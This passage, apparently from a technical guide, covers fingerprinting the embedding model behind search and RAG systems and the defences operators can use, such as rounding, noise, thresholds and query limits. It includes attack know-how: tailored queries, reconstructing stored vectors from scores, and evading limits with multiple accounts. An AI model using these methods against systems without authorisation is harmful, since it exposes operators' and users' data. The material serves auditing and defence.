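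After finding a near match, the auditor should run more tests before naming a related model. The auditor can try more prefixes and precisions and check whether the error is larger for certain topics or text lengths. An error concentrated in one subject may indicate fine-tuning on that subject. Public fine-tuned models are also worth adding to the candidate list, such as one on Hugging Face that was fine-tuned from bge-large-en-v1.5.

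If the provider advertises a particular model and the scores don't match it, the auditor should ask for the exact version, prefixes and precision and repeat the comparison with those settings. If the scores still don't match and the owner has turned off reranking and other processing, the auditor can report that the scores are inconsistent with the advertised configuration. Calling this deliberate substitution would require other evidence, since a configuration mistake can produce the same result.

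## Identifying the model when scores are hidden

Many systems return documents or answers without scores, so the auditor can't compare cosines. But which documents they retrieve still depends on the embedding model, and the results differ more between models than their similar benchmark results suggest. In their reproducibility study, Wang and colleagues ran a BGE, an E5 and a Qwen model on the same 5,000 passages and 100 queries. On average, each pair of models shared 43% to 54% of their top 50 results.

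The models also put the shared documents in different orders. Kendall's tau is the share of document pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.38 for BGE and E5, so they reversed about 31% of the pairs. Tacheny's models reversed only 8% to 15% of comparisons between separate sentence pairs. The difference is plausible because the top results for one query tend to have similar scores, so a small change in score can swap two results.

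### Eliminating candidates by their results

The Embedding Inference Attack, which Raelijohn and colleagues published in July 2026, needs only an unordered list of the retrieved documents for each question. The auditor has a copy of the document collection, sends the same question to the system and to every candidate model, and rules out any candidate that returns a different set of documents. The auditor repeats this with new questions until one candidate remains.

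The team tested 13 open embedding models on about 7,400 passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages and real search queries. A language model wrote 7,433 questions about these passages. The team hid each embedding model in turn and used the other twelve as candidates.

| Documents returned | Questions that separated the hidden model from all others | The same, when the system used a reranker |
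|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,249 (17%) | 1,860 (25%) |
| 5 | 4,547 (61%) | 4,877 (66%) |

If 17% of questions each eliminate every wrong candidate, an auditor who picks questions at random would need about six to find one. In practice fewer may be enough, because the other questions each eliminate some of the wrong candidates.

Unusual inputs worked even better. The team tried 11 strings of random characters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself. With three documents per list, all 33 inputs distinguished the hidden model from the others. No document answers such an input well, so small differences between models probably determine which documents appear. An operator can block many of these results by requiring a minimum similarity.

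Raelijohn and colleagues repeated the test in AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG tool, with three embedding models. The language model usually refused to answer random strings, which it treated as typing errors. But the tool had already retrieved passages and still showed them, so the refusal did not protect the embedding model from identification.

### Two assumptions and the reranker result

The attack assumes that the collection is public and that the auditor's copy is up to date. Suppose the system has added new documents, which now make up a fifth of its collection. If they are as likely as the old ones to match a question, the chance that the three best documents are all old is

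$$0.8^3\approx 0.51$$

Even the right model would therefore return a different set for about half the questions when run on the outdated copy, so an auditor who rules out candidates after one mismatch would soon rule out the right model.

The attack also assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If it isn't, and the auditor stops when one candidate remains, the auditor will wrongly identify that candidate as the model. Sending more questions is a simple precaution, since a wrong candidate will probably fail one of them too.

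The reranker figures don't show that the attack can identify a model behind a reranker, even though they look favorable to the auditor. In this test, the hidden system used a reranker to choose the final documents from the embedding model's first 25, but the candidates had no reranker. Suppose the hidden model ranks documents A, B and C first, and the reranker selects A, D and F. A copy of the right model without a reranker still returns A, B and C, so the auditor would eliminate it along with the others. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the hidden model was never among the candidates.

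An auditor who knows the reranker can add it to every candidate model. Otherwise, the auditor can use a weaker test and check whether all the documents the system returns are among the candidate's first 25. The right model always passes if the reranker receives 25 documents, but similar models may also pass.

### Working without a copy of the collection

TellTail, which Garra and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the first assumption. The auditor sends 20 ordinary questions, pools all the passages that come back, and then searches this pool with each candidate model, using the same questions. The right model should reproduce the system's lists exactly, because a passage that outranked millions of others in the full collection also outranks the few others in the pool.

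TellTail accepts a candidate only if all 20 lists match. It names the model if exactly one candidate passes, returns "unknown" if none does, and abstains if several do. It uses 20 questions however many candidates there are.

This strict rule depends on an exact search. Garra and colleagues compared each query with all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, but many large systems save time with an approximate search that can miss a good match. If the search misses a passage for one question but returns it for another, the passage still enters the pool, and the right model may fail because it puts that passage in the first question's list. The auditor could accept 18 matches out of 20, after checking with known models how often a wrong candidate reaches that number.

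An auditor tried to identify 53 embedding models, one at a time, with only 19 of them as candidates. For the other 34, the correct answer was "unknown". An auditor who always gave that answer would be right 64% of the time, so a success rate near 64% is little evidence that the auditor can identify models.

For cases where ordinary questions reveal too little, the team also built queries tailored to each candidate model. These queries pull an unrelated passage or topic into that model's top results but seldom do so with other models.

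| What the auditor sees | Queries | Correct answers, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 passages, in order | 20 ordinary | 53 (100%) |
| Top 3 passages, unordered | 20 ordinary, on one topic | 37 (69.8%) |
| Top 5 passages, unordered | 20 ordinary, on one topic | about 50 (95%) |
| Top 3 passages, unordered | 400, mostly tailored | 50 (94.3%) |
| Generated answers only | 190 tailored | 49 (92.5%) |
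| Answers from Open WebUI, with query rewriting and a reranker | 190 tailored | 44 (83.0%) |

A wrong candidate is unlikely to get every order right, which helps explain the perfect result with ordered lists. If it reversed the top two passages as often as BGE and E5 reversed pairs, it would have about a 0.06% chance (0.69²⁰) of getting the order right for 20 independent questions. One question was enough when the system returned ten passages in order, since ten passages have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

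### Why questions on one topic work better

When the order of the passages was hidden, the choice of questions made a big difference. Twenty questions on unrelated subjects gave at most 58% correct answers, even with 50 passages per list, which is worse than always answering "unknown". Twenty questions about Harry Potter gave about 95% with five or more passages per list.

Unrelated questions do little to separate candidate models when the order of results is hidden, mostly because of what the pool contains. Suppose one question is about the strength of two painkillers and another is about where spiny lobsters live, and the system returns two passages for each, so the pool holds four. Any competent model will pick the two painkiller passages for the first question and the two lobster passages for the second, so every candidate passes. The order within each pair can still differ between models,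 which is why unrelated questions work well when the auditor can see that order.

Now suppose one question asks how the golden snitch ends a Quidditch match and the other asks which positions the players have. All four passages in the pool are about Quidditch, and several could answer either question, so a wrong candidate is much more likely to return a different pair.

Garra and colleagues found support for this explanation when they repeated the test on about 2,400 medical passages, where even randomly chosen medical questions retrieve passages on related subjects. With unordered lists of more than five passages, the test was 100% correct. When the questions were all about neurological disorders, three passages per list were enough.

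### Why longer lists help one strategy and hurt the other

Ordinary questions work better with longer lists because a wrong candidate has to match every passage, while the right model matches at any length. If a wrong candidate agreed with the system on each passage 80% of the time, independently, it would match a list of three 51% of the time and a list of ten only 11% of the time. In the unordered test with questions on one topic, lists of ten were enough to identify all 19 candidates without accepting any of the other 34 models. The Embedding Inference Attack showed the same trend when the lists grew from three documents to five.

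With tailored queries, the auditor instead checks whether one particular passage appears. The right model might rank it first and a wrong model 50th. Only the right model would return it in a list of three, but both would return it in a list of 50, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart if that list were unordered. With ordered lists, the auditor can ignore everything after the third passage, so the success rate stayed at 94.3% for all lists longer than three.

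TellTail normally accepts a candidate if more than half of the queries tailored to it work, which suits short lists. For lists of 20 passages, a threshold of about 70% was better. At thresholds from 60% to 80%, the success rate stayed above 80% for every list length tested.

The auditor can therefore choose a strategy based on how the interface returns results. Ordinary questions are enough if the results are ordered or number at least five. Tailored queries are useful for shorter unordered lists, but the number needed grows with the number of candidates. At 20 queries per candidate, the 288 variants from the earlier example would need 5,760 queries.

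### When only generated answers are visible

If a chat tool hides the passages it retrieves, the auditor can't build a pool. Tailored queries still work because they can change the subject of the passages the language model receives, and therefore the subject of its answer. In the main test, the language model received the top three passages, and a second language model judged whether each answer was about the target topic, Harry Potter.

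When the system used the model a query was built for, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 retrieved passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 when it used other models. Ten queries per candidate model were enough to identify the model correctly in 49 of 53 cases, and two per candidate gave more than 80% accuracy.

For this test, the auditor has to know enough about the collection to choose a topic it covers, but the collection does not have to be broad. On the medical passages, with kidney disease as the target topic and 20 queries per candidate, the success rate was again 92.5%.

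### Query rewriting and reranking in a real application

Garra and colleagues also tested their own installation of Open WebUI, a popular RAG application. They loaded a Harry Potter novel and several computer science textbooks, and the application cut them into chunks of 1,000 characters. A language model rewrote the queries before the search. A reranker then chose three of the first 100 chunks, and the auditor saw only the final answer.

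The success rate fell to 83.0%. The auditor correctly named 16 of the 19 candidates and rejected 28 of the other 34 models. The auditor wrongly accepted the remaining six, so only 16 of the 22 acceptances were right. That share would be higher the more often the hidden model was on the list.

Query rewriting caused most of the failures. Without it, 96% of the tailored queries filled the top three results entirely with chunks from the novel when the system used the intended model. With rewriting, 84% did, although the team had taken steps to limit it. Of the 23 queries that stopped working, 18 were tailored to nomic-modernbert, qwen-0.6b and qwen-4b, the three candidates that the auditor missed. Only five of the ten queries for qwen-4b had worked even without rewriting.

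The six false acceptances may have a different cause. The collection covered only two subjects, so a query that only steered a model away from computer science would still retrieve text from the novel. Garra and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test a more varied collection in Open WebUI.

Reranking made almost no difference to the tailored queries. The team compared 10,070 runs with and without the reranker. In the 6,395 where the rewriting step produced the same search query both times, the reranker never changed whether all three final chunks came from the novel. On the intended model, 70.5% of the tailored queries filled all 100 places in the reranker's input with chunks from the novel, so it had no other chunks to choose from.

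This result doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, which depend on an exact match between lists. A reranker can replace any of the passages, and the right model may then fail to match, as in the Embedding Inference Attack. Query rewriting causes a similar problem because the system searches for something other than the auditor's question. According to Open WebUI's documentation, when the application uses an external database, it runs all the rewritten queries at the same time and merges their results by rank, so the final list may not be the model's ranking for any single query.

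Open WebUI shows the search queries it used and the sources it found. An auditor who can see these can run the candidate models on the rewritten queries instead of the original question. Neither study tested hybrid search, where keyword matching would also change the result lists.

### Which models the methods confuse

The most persistent error involved two models from the same developer. With tailored queries, TellTail mistook nomic-v1, which was not a candidate, for the candidate nomic-v1.5. When only answers were visible, nomic-v1 got the highest possible score on the queries built for nomic-v1.5, so no threshold could separate the two models.

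Nomic Embed v1 and v1.5 have much in common. According to *Unboxing Nomic Embed v1.5* (Nomic, 2024), Nomic started v1.5 from an earlier training stage of Nomic Embed and fine-tuned it on that model's existing data. The main change was a training method that lets users shorten the vectors. In the benchmark results Nomic publishes on the model's Hugging Face page, v1 scores 62.39 and v1.5 scores 62.28 with full-length vectors.

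The two models can still be distinguished despite their similar training. With ordinary questions on one topic and unordered lists of ten, TellTail identified every candidate correctly and did not accept nomic-v1. The tailored queries failed because they test for one strong response that both versions share, while long lists also reveal small differences in ranking. An auditor who gets nomic-v1.5 from tailored queries should report both versions, or use ordinary questions to separate them if the system shows its passages.

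Adding nomic-v1 to the candidate set would not fully solve the problem. If the hidden model were nomic-v1, its own queries and those for version 1.5 would probably both work, so TellTail would abstain, which is still better than naming the wrong version.

TellTail's tailored queries also caused it to misidentify gte-base as bge-base, and Garra and colleagues found no clear reason. In an earlier comparison by Caspari and colleagues, gte-base was closer to bge-base than to any other model in the study. This makes it more plausible that the two models respond similarly to the same query, but it does not explain why they are similar.

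The hardest known case, telling apart bge-large, UAE-Large-V1 and mxbai-embed-large-v1, remains untested. These models looked almost identical in that comparison. All three were among TellTail's 53 models, but none was one of the 19 candidates, so the auditor only had to avoid mistaking them for a candidate. Raelijohn and colleagues did include close relatives, such as the first and second versions of three E5 models, and found questions that separated them.

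### What the name does not settle

Neither study determines the dimension or the similarity measure. An auditor who identifies e5-small can look up its 384 dimensions, but that number does not come from the result lists. If the answer is "unknown", the auditor has nothing to look up. Unordered lists of ten results can't establish the dimension either, because some model with 21 dimensions could produce all of them.

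Even an auditor who identifies the model correctly may not know the dimension. Nomic-v1.5 supports any dimension from 64 to 768, and cutting its vectors from 768 to 256 reduces storage by two thirds while lowering the benchmark score only from 62.28 to 61.04. An auditor could treat each common dimension as a separate candidate and look for differences in the lists, but neither study tried this.

The similarity measure is equally uncertain. Raelijohn and colleagues used only cosine, and Garra and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, which removes the difference between the three measures. A developer's documentation gives the recommended measure, but the operator may have used another. If a model's vectors have unequal lengths, the auditor has to run the model once with each measure.

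## Limiting what scores reveal

Operators can hide the dimension much more easily than the model's name. Counting dimensions takes more than a thousand rows of precise scores, so returning fewer or coarser scores can prevent it. Naming the model takes a few hundred scores or about 20 questions that look like normal use. Most defences also make the system less useful, and auditors rely on the same signals as attackers.

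### The warning from face recognition

A face login system stores a vector for each user's photograph and compares it with the vector of a new photograph. Tan and Zhou (2019), in *Do Not Return Similarity*, describe a self-service machine at a Chinese border-control office that showed users the similarity score. None of the five AI system developers they asked considered the score sensitive. One thought it was necessary, because staff use it to check whether poor light or shadows are causing failed logins.

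Each returned distance gives an attacker one equation for the stored vector. In a plane, the distances to two known points leave at most two possible positions, and in *n* dimensions *n* distances do the same. Face vectors vary mainly along a few directions, so fewer distances are enough in practice. For a model with 512 dimensions, 39 distances reduced the average error to 10% of the system's threshold for accepting two photographs as the same person. Tan and Zhou then trained a network to turn vectors back into photographs, and the face model matched about 94% of the reconstructed photographs to the right person.

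The same algebra applies to text. An attacker who has identified an open model can compute the vector of any query. If a system reports exact cosines between 768 varied queries and a hidden document, the attacker has 768 linear equations for the document's 768 coordinates. Embedding inversion may then recover some of the text. This is a serious risk if a system returns scores for documents that the user isn't allowed to read. Rounding makes the recovered vector less accurate.

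### Withholding scores

If a system returns only short lists without scores, an outsider can't count its dimensions or compare its cosines with those of candidate models, but can still usually identify the model from the results. Without scores, users can't choose their own cut-offs, find duplicates or tell when even the best result is a poor match. A reasonable compromise is to show scores only to administrators and remove them from all other responses, including any debugging fields that the search page doesn't display.

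Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a hidden score. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, attacked face recognition systems that return only accept or reject. The attacker starts with one vector that the system accepts and one that it rejects, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them, halving the interval 20 times to find a point on the boundary. With 512-dimensional vectors and cosine similarity, 512 such points determine the stored vector, which takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 attempts. Finding the first accepted vector takes another 100 attempts on average if the system wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, or 1,000 if it accepts 0.1%.

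Depending on the face model and settings, the attack recovered 97.6% to 100% of the stored vectors almost exactly. Adding a face-image generator, which favours realistic solutions, reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000. With scores, the team's best method needed about 50. Withholding scores therefore raised the number of attempts about 40-fold but did not stop the attack.

These attackers could submit any vector, but a search user can only submit texts. The closest equivalent in a search system is the adjustable minimum similarity described earlier. At 14 requests per score, the 1.44 million cells of a 1,200 × 1,200 table would take about 20 million requests, or 23 days at ten per second. The actual number of requests could be much lower, because one response may show which of many documents meet the minimum. An operator who hides scores should therefore keep the minimum fixed or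 offer only a few settings.

### Rounding

Rounding to two decimals hides the dimension of most real models, because their weaker directions disappear in the rounding error. It does much less to hide the name. If two scores differ by *D* and the system rounds to steps of *h*, with *D* smaller than *h*, the chance that they round to different values is

$$\frac{D}{h}$$

Suppose a close relative of the hidden model gives scores that differ from the hidden model's by 0.001. When both are rounded to two decimals, about 10% of the scores will disagree. For a copy of the hidden model on different hardware, whose scores differ by 0.0002, about 2% will disagree. A few hundred pairs are enough to distinguish the relative from the copy. Unrelated models are easy to reject even when scores are rounded to one decimal. If a wrong candidate's errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it matches the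 hidden model on about half of the pairs, and on all of 20 pairs only about once in a million attempts.

Rounding scores is old advice in biometrics. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024), in *Reversing the Irreversible*, report that the BioAPI Consortium, an industry standards group, recommends returning only rounded scores, with rounding steps as large as recognition accuracy allows. Rounding hides small improvements in the score, which stops many attacks that repeatedly alter an image and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of these attacks still work, and coarse scores make recognition less accurate.

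The main drawback of rounding similarity scores is that it creates ties. An E5 model's scores usually lie between 0.7 and 1.0, so at two decimals they take only about 30 different values. A search operator can avoid most of this problem by ranking documents on exact scores and rounding only the numbers that users see.

### Adding random noise

If the system adds new noise to every response, an outsider can repeat the request and average the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging 100 responses reduces the standard error to 0.001, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0001. Making that many requests per pair is practical for a few pairs but not for a full table.

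The operator can stop an outsider from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by computing it from a secret key and the two texts, so that the same pair always gets the same error. The outsider may get around this by adding spaces or changing capital letters in ways the model ignores, which gives the same vectors but new noise. The operator therefore has to normalize the texts as the model's tokenizer does before computing the noise.

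Noise that is fixed for each pair still averages out over many different pairs. Suppose two candidates' scores typically differ by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ. With *n* pairs, the best test separates the candidates by

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. If δ is 0.001 and σ is 0.01, then 3,600 pairs give a separation of 6. A cut-off halfway between the candidates is three standard deviations from each and picks the wrong one about 0.1% of the time. Unrelated models differ far more, so a handful of pairs is usually enough.

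The same noise is a better defence against counting dimensions. In a 2,000 × 2,000 table, it raises the noise ceiling to about 0.9, while the singular values of an evenly spread 768-dimensional model average 2.6. The noise hides the weaker directions, and most real models have many of them. This defence works only if the operator adds noise to each score separately. Adding it once to each stored vector doesn't raise the rank of the table, so the drop after the *d*-th singular value remains.

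Changing the vectors also changes the search results. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that CAPRISE, an academic scheme that perturbs embeddings, must retrieve at least 108 to 571 candidates to reliably include the true top ten.

### Rescaling scores without changing their order

An operator can pass every cosine through a secret increasing function before returning it. This hides the typical score level, which is a clue to the model family, and prevents direct comparison with a candidate model's cosines. But it preserves the order of the scores, so an outsider can still test whether a candidate ranks pairs in the same order. They can also plot the system's scores against the candidate's cosines. The points will lie on a single curve if the candidate is the right model and scatter otherwise. The outsider can then use the curve to recover the original cosines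 and, if the scores are precise enough, count the dimensions.

Rescaling can still be worthwhile because it makes scores easier to use. Tacheny fitted curves that turn cosines into estimates of human similarity ratings. Among pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73%, depending on the model. After rescaling, the range was 79% to 86%. One of the three types of curve was a step function, which also merges nearby scores into ties, as rounding does.

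The operator has to fit a new curve for each new model. The estimates also depend on how people rated the texts. The estimates no longer matched the human ratings on two datasets with different rating instructions.

Rescaling each result list separately hides more, because scores from different queries are no longer comparable. But min-max rescaling gives the best result a score of 1 even if nothing in the collection is relevant.

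### Short result lists

An attacker can't establish a dimension much above 50 from lists of 50 scores, but can still identify the model from very short lists. Garra and colleagues tested systems that return only one passage per query. With ordinary questions, an attacker could no longer identify any of the 19 candidate models without also mistaking some unknown models for candidates. With 400 mostly tailored queries, an attacker could identify 58% of the candidates without a false match, and all of them if they accepted two false matches among the 34 unknown models.

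Users may miss relevant documents if result lists are short. The operator must also close ways around the limit, such as a "next page" button. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues describe a similar loophole in language models, where users who can ban individual tokens can recover the whole ranking by repeatedly banning the most likely one. A search filter that excludes documents the user has already seen exposes the ranking of documents in the same way. Filters that restrict a search to chosen documents are also risky if the system returns scores, because an outsider can use these filters to fill in a complete table of scores.

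### Minimum-score thresholds

Raelijohn and colleagues tested a system that discards documents that score below a minimum cosine similarity. They counted how many of their 7,433 generated questions still separated the hidden model from all other candidates. They also measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in a model's first 1,000 results.

| Minimum cosine | Separating questions, 3 documents | Separating questions, 5 documents | Recall, all-MiniLM | Recall, e5-large-v2 | Recall, LaBSE |
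|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 4,547 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.542 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 4,545 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.542 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 2,244 | 0.932 | 0.978 | 0.146 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 721 | 0.818 | 0.978 | 0.017 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 35 | 0.394 | 0.978 | 0.001 |

A threshold of 0.50 also stopped all 33 unusual inputs, such as random characters, from separating the models. At a threshold of 0.25, 30 of them still separated the models.

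A threshold does less harm to users who read only the first few results. Mean reciprocal rank gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Within the top ten results, all-MiniLM's average fell from 0.305 to 0.300 at a threshold of 0.60, and to 0.209 at 0.75.

The fall from 1,249 questions to 8 overstates the protection. The count includes only questions that each rule out every wrong candidate, but an attacker can combine questions that each rule out some of them. An attacker with a copy of the collection can also run the candidates locally, guess the threshold and choose useful questions in advance.

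The threshold can itself help identify the model. At 0.75, e5-large-v2 returned an average of 998.6 of a possible 1,000 documents, gtr-t5-base returned 37, all-MiniLM 12 and LaBSE none. An outsider who knows the threshold can therefore estimate the model's score level from the number of results. Even a list capped at three documents may help, because it will nearly always be full with some models and often empty with others.

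These numbers also show why e5-large-v2's recall didn't change. The threshold removes almost nothing from its results, so it gives an E5 system almost no protection. Raelijohn and colleagues recommend adapting the threshold to the model to preserve search quality. If the operator sets it so that typical queries keep about the same number of results with any model, the number of results also reveals less about which model is in use.

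### Keyword search, rerankers and decoys

In a hybrid system, the score and order of results depend partly on the words the query shares with each document. This makes it harder to determine the similarity measure and dimension, but an outsider can reduce the effect by writing queries that share no words with the documents. With a multilingual model, a question in another language may be enough. If the system adds the keyword and vector scores with fixed weights, these queries get a keyword score of zero, so the combined score is a multiple of the vector score.

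Other hybrid systems combine positions instead of scores. A common formula gives a document 1/(60 + position) for each list it appears in. A document that ranks third in vector search and is missing from the keyword results gets 1/63, or about 0.016. An observer can work out the document's position from that number, but not its cosine. Garra and colleagues leave hybrid search to future work, so its effect on their method is unknown. Many operators use hybrid search anyway because it helps with names and product codes, but it needs a second index and some tuning.

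A reranker hides the embedding model's scores if the system returns only the reranker's scores, but it slows down each search. In tests by Raelijohn and colleagues, adding a reranker increased the number of ordinary questions that distinguished the hidden model from the wrong candidates. However, an outsider who doesn't copy the reranker may also reject the right model. Tailored queries work almost as well with a reranker as without one. Query rewriting reduces their effectiveness more, but they still usually identified the model when Open WebUI used both reranking and query rewriting.

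Raelijohn and colleagues also discuss hiding the retrieved passages or mixing in decoys. Hiding passages prevents users from checking an answer's sources, and generated answers still reveal the model in most cases. Decoys can make a RAG system's answers worse. They prevent exact matches between result lists, but if the system chooses new decoys each time, an outsider can repeat the query and keep the documents that always appear.

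### Limits on bulk queries

A query limit protects the dimension only if it counts scores rather than requests, because one request may return a whole row of the table. With a limit of 1,000 scores per account per day, collecting a 1,200 × 1,200 table would take almost four years, but collecting the 300 scores needed to name a model would still take only one day.

An attacker can use several accounts to fill a table, so operators also need to watch for coordinated use. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi et al., 2026) notes that attacks are less likely to succeed if they need many attempts, because systems may limit or detect them. An operator can easily notice thousands of unrelated texts from one account, but not 20 questions about Harry Potter. Strict limits also affect customers who compare large collections, so the operator may need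 to approve higher limits for them and for auditors.

### Rotating or shortening the vectors

Rotating all vectors with a secret matrix doesn't change any similarity score, so it has no effect on the methods described here. It can help if someone steals the stored vectors, but only while the matrix stays secret. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 embeddings that users had deleted but the database had kept. The study measured how closely reconstructed texts matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotation lowered the text match from 0.207 to 0.073, but undoing the rotation with the matrix from the server raised the match to 0.215.

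An attacker may not need the matrix. *SHARD* (2026) shows that an attacker who has some original vectors and their rotated versions can estimate the rotation. With exact vectors, 768 independent pairs determine a rotation in 768 dimensions. An attacker who has identified the model and knows some of the stored texts can compute the original vectors for those texts, and then only needs to obtain the rotated ones.

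Stretching the vectors along some directions changes the scores, but it usually changes the search results too. It doesn't change the rank of the score table. An outsider who has the right candidate model can also work out the stretch from a large table of scores. In 768 dimensions, the stretch's effect on dot products depends on 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 unknown numbers, while a 1,200 × 1,200 table provides 1.44 million equations.

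Shortening vectors saves storage and usually makes search slightly worse, but it adds little secrecy. Cutting them from 768 to 256 coordinates only changes the inferred dimension to 256, and an outsider can shorten the candidate models' vectors in the same way. An unusual length such as 300 would even suggest that the operator had shortened the vectors, since few models produce vectors of that length.

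### A self-test for operators

Operators know their system's embedding dimension, model family and distance metric, so they can measure how much work it takes an outsider to infer them. Ideally, a colleague who doesn't know which model is in use should run the test from an ordinary user account.

1. List every number and control available to users, including hidden response fields, filters, further pages and adjustable thresholds.
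2. Request 20 pairs repeatedly. Average the scores and compare them with the exact values in the server's logs.
3. Compute a table of 2,000 × 2,000 exact scores offline. Apply the same conversion, rounding and noise as the public interface, and check whether the singular values reveal the dimension.
4. Compare 300 public scores with those of at least 20 candidate models. Include close relatives of the real model, and record how many pairs it takes before the right one clearly leads.
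5. Remove the real model from the candidates and repeat the comparison. This shows whether an outsider would wrongly name a relative.
6. Hide the scores and ask 20 questions on one topic. Collect the returned passages, search them with each candidate and count the matching lists.
7. Measure search quality with and without each defence, using real queries and known relevant documents.

Step 3 puts no load on the live system, but the operator should check a few simulated scores against real responses. If the dimension is hidden only because the texts were too similar, a more careful outsider may still find it. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, the reranker or the format of the scores.

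### Secrecy and outside audits

Garra and colleagues advise operators not to treat the model's identity as a secret, and to defend against the attacks that knowing it makes possible. The evidence supports this advice for open models. Their method usually works even with only generated answers, and hiding more information would also make the system harder to use. Operators can protect themselves better by controlling who adds documents, securing the stored vectors and withholding scores for documents that a user can't read.

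The advice is less convincing for a private model. Outsiders can't run it as a candidate, so they can at best answer "unknown" or find a public relative. Attacks designed for the relative may also work on the private model, but the operator still has some reason to keep the private model's details secret.

Limiting what scores reveal may hurt auditors more than attackers. An attacker can act on a guess that is usually right and try again if it fails, but an auditor needs much stronger evidence to accuse a provider of substituting a model. A dishonest provider could also hide a substitution by rounding scores or adding noise to them, and describe this as a security measure.

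Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues suggest a compromise for language models, in which token rankings are long enough to distinguish a model from a closely related one but too short to reveal its output matrix accurately. For Pythia-70M, this means rankings of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens. These figures don't apply to search systems, which return much shorter lists.

A search operator could instead let auditors score 300 pairs of texts, using each text only once. These scores are enough to check most advertised models, but they reveal nothing about the dimension, because even a two-dimensional model can produce any 300 cosines when the angle of each pair can be set separately. Auditors should choose new texts for every test. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could recognize the test texts and run the advertised model only on those.

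### Which defence blocks which inference

| Defence | Similarity measure | Dimension | Model or family | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding scores | Mostly hidden | Hidden if lists are short | Still identifiable from results | No custom cut-offs or duplicate checks |
| Rounding to two decimals | Little effect | Hidden for most models | Takes more pairs | Ties |
| New noise for each request | Little effect after averaging | Much harder | Repeats or more pairs remove it | Scores change between requests |
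| Noise fixed for each pair | Harder to determine | Much harder | Takes more pairs | Less accurate scores |
| Increasing rescaling | Harder to determine | Possible after undoing the curve | Hides score levels but not order | A new curve for each model |
| Short result lists | Harder to determine | Hidden unless filters or pages bypass the limit | Little effect | Missed documents |
| Minimum score | Little effect | Harder because cells are missing | Fewer useful questions, but the number of results is a clue | Depends strongly on the model |
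| Keyword and vector search combined | Often hidden | Harder | Untested | A second index and tuning |
| Reranker | Hidden if only its scores appear | Hidden if only its scores appear | Little effect on tailored queries | Slower searches |
| Limit on the number of scores | No effect | Much slower to find | Little effect | Restricts large customers and auditors |
| Secret rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Almost none |
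| Shortened vectors | No effect | Reveals the shorter length | One more variant of each candidate | Slightly worse search |
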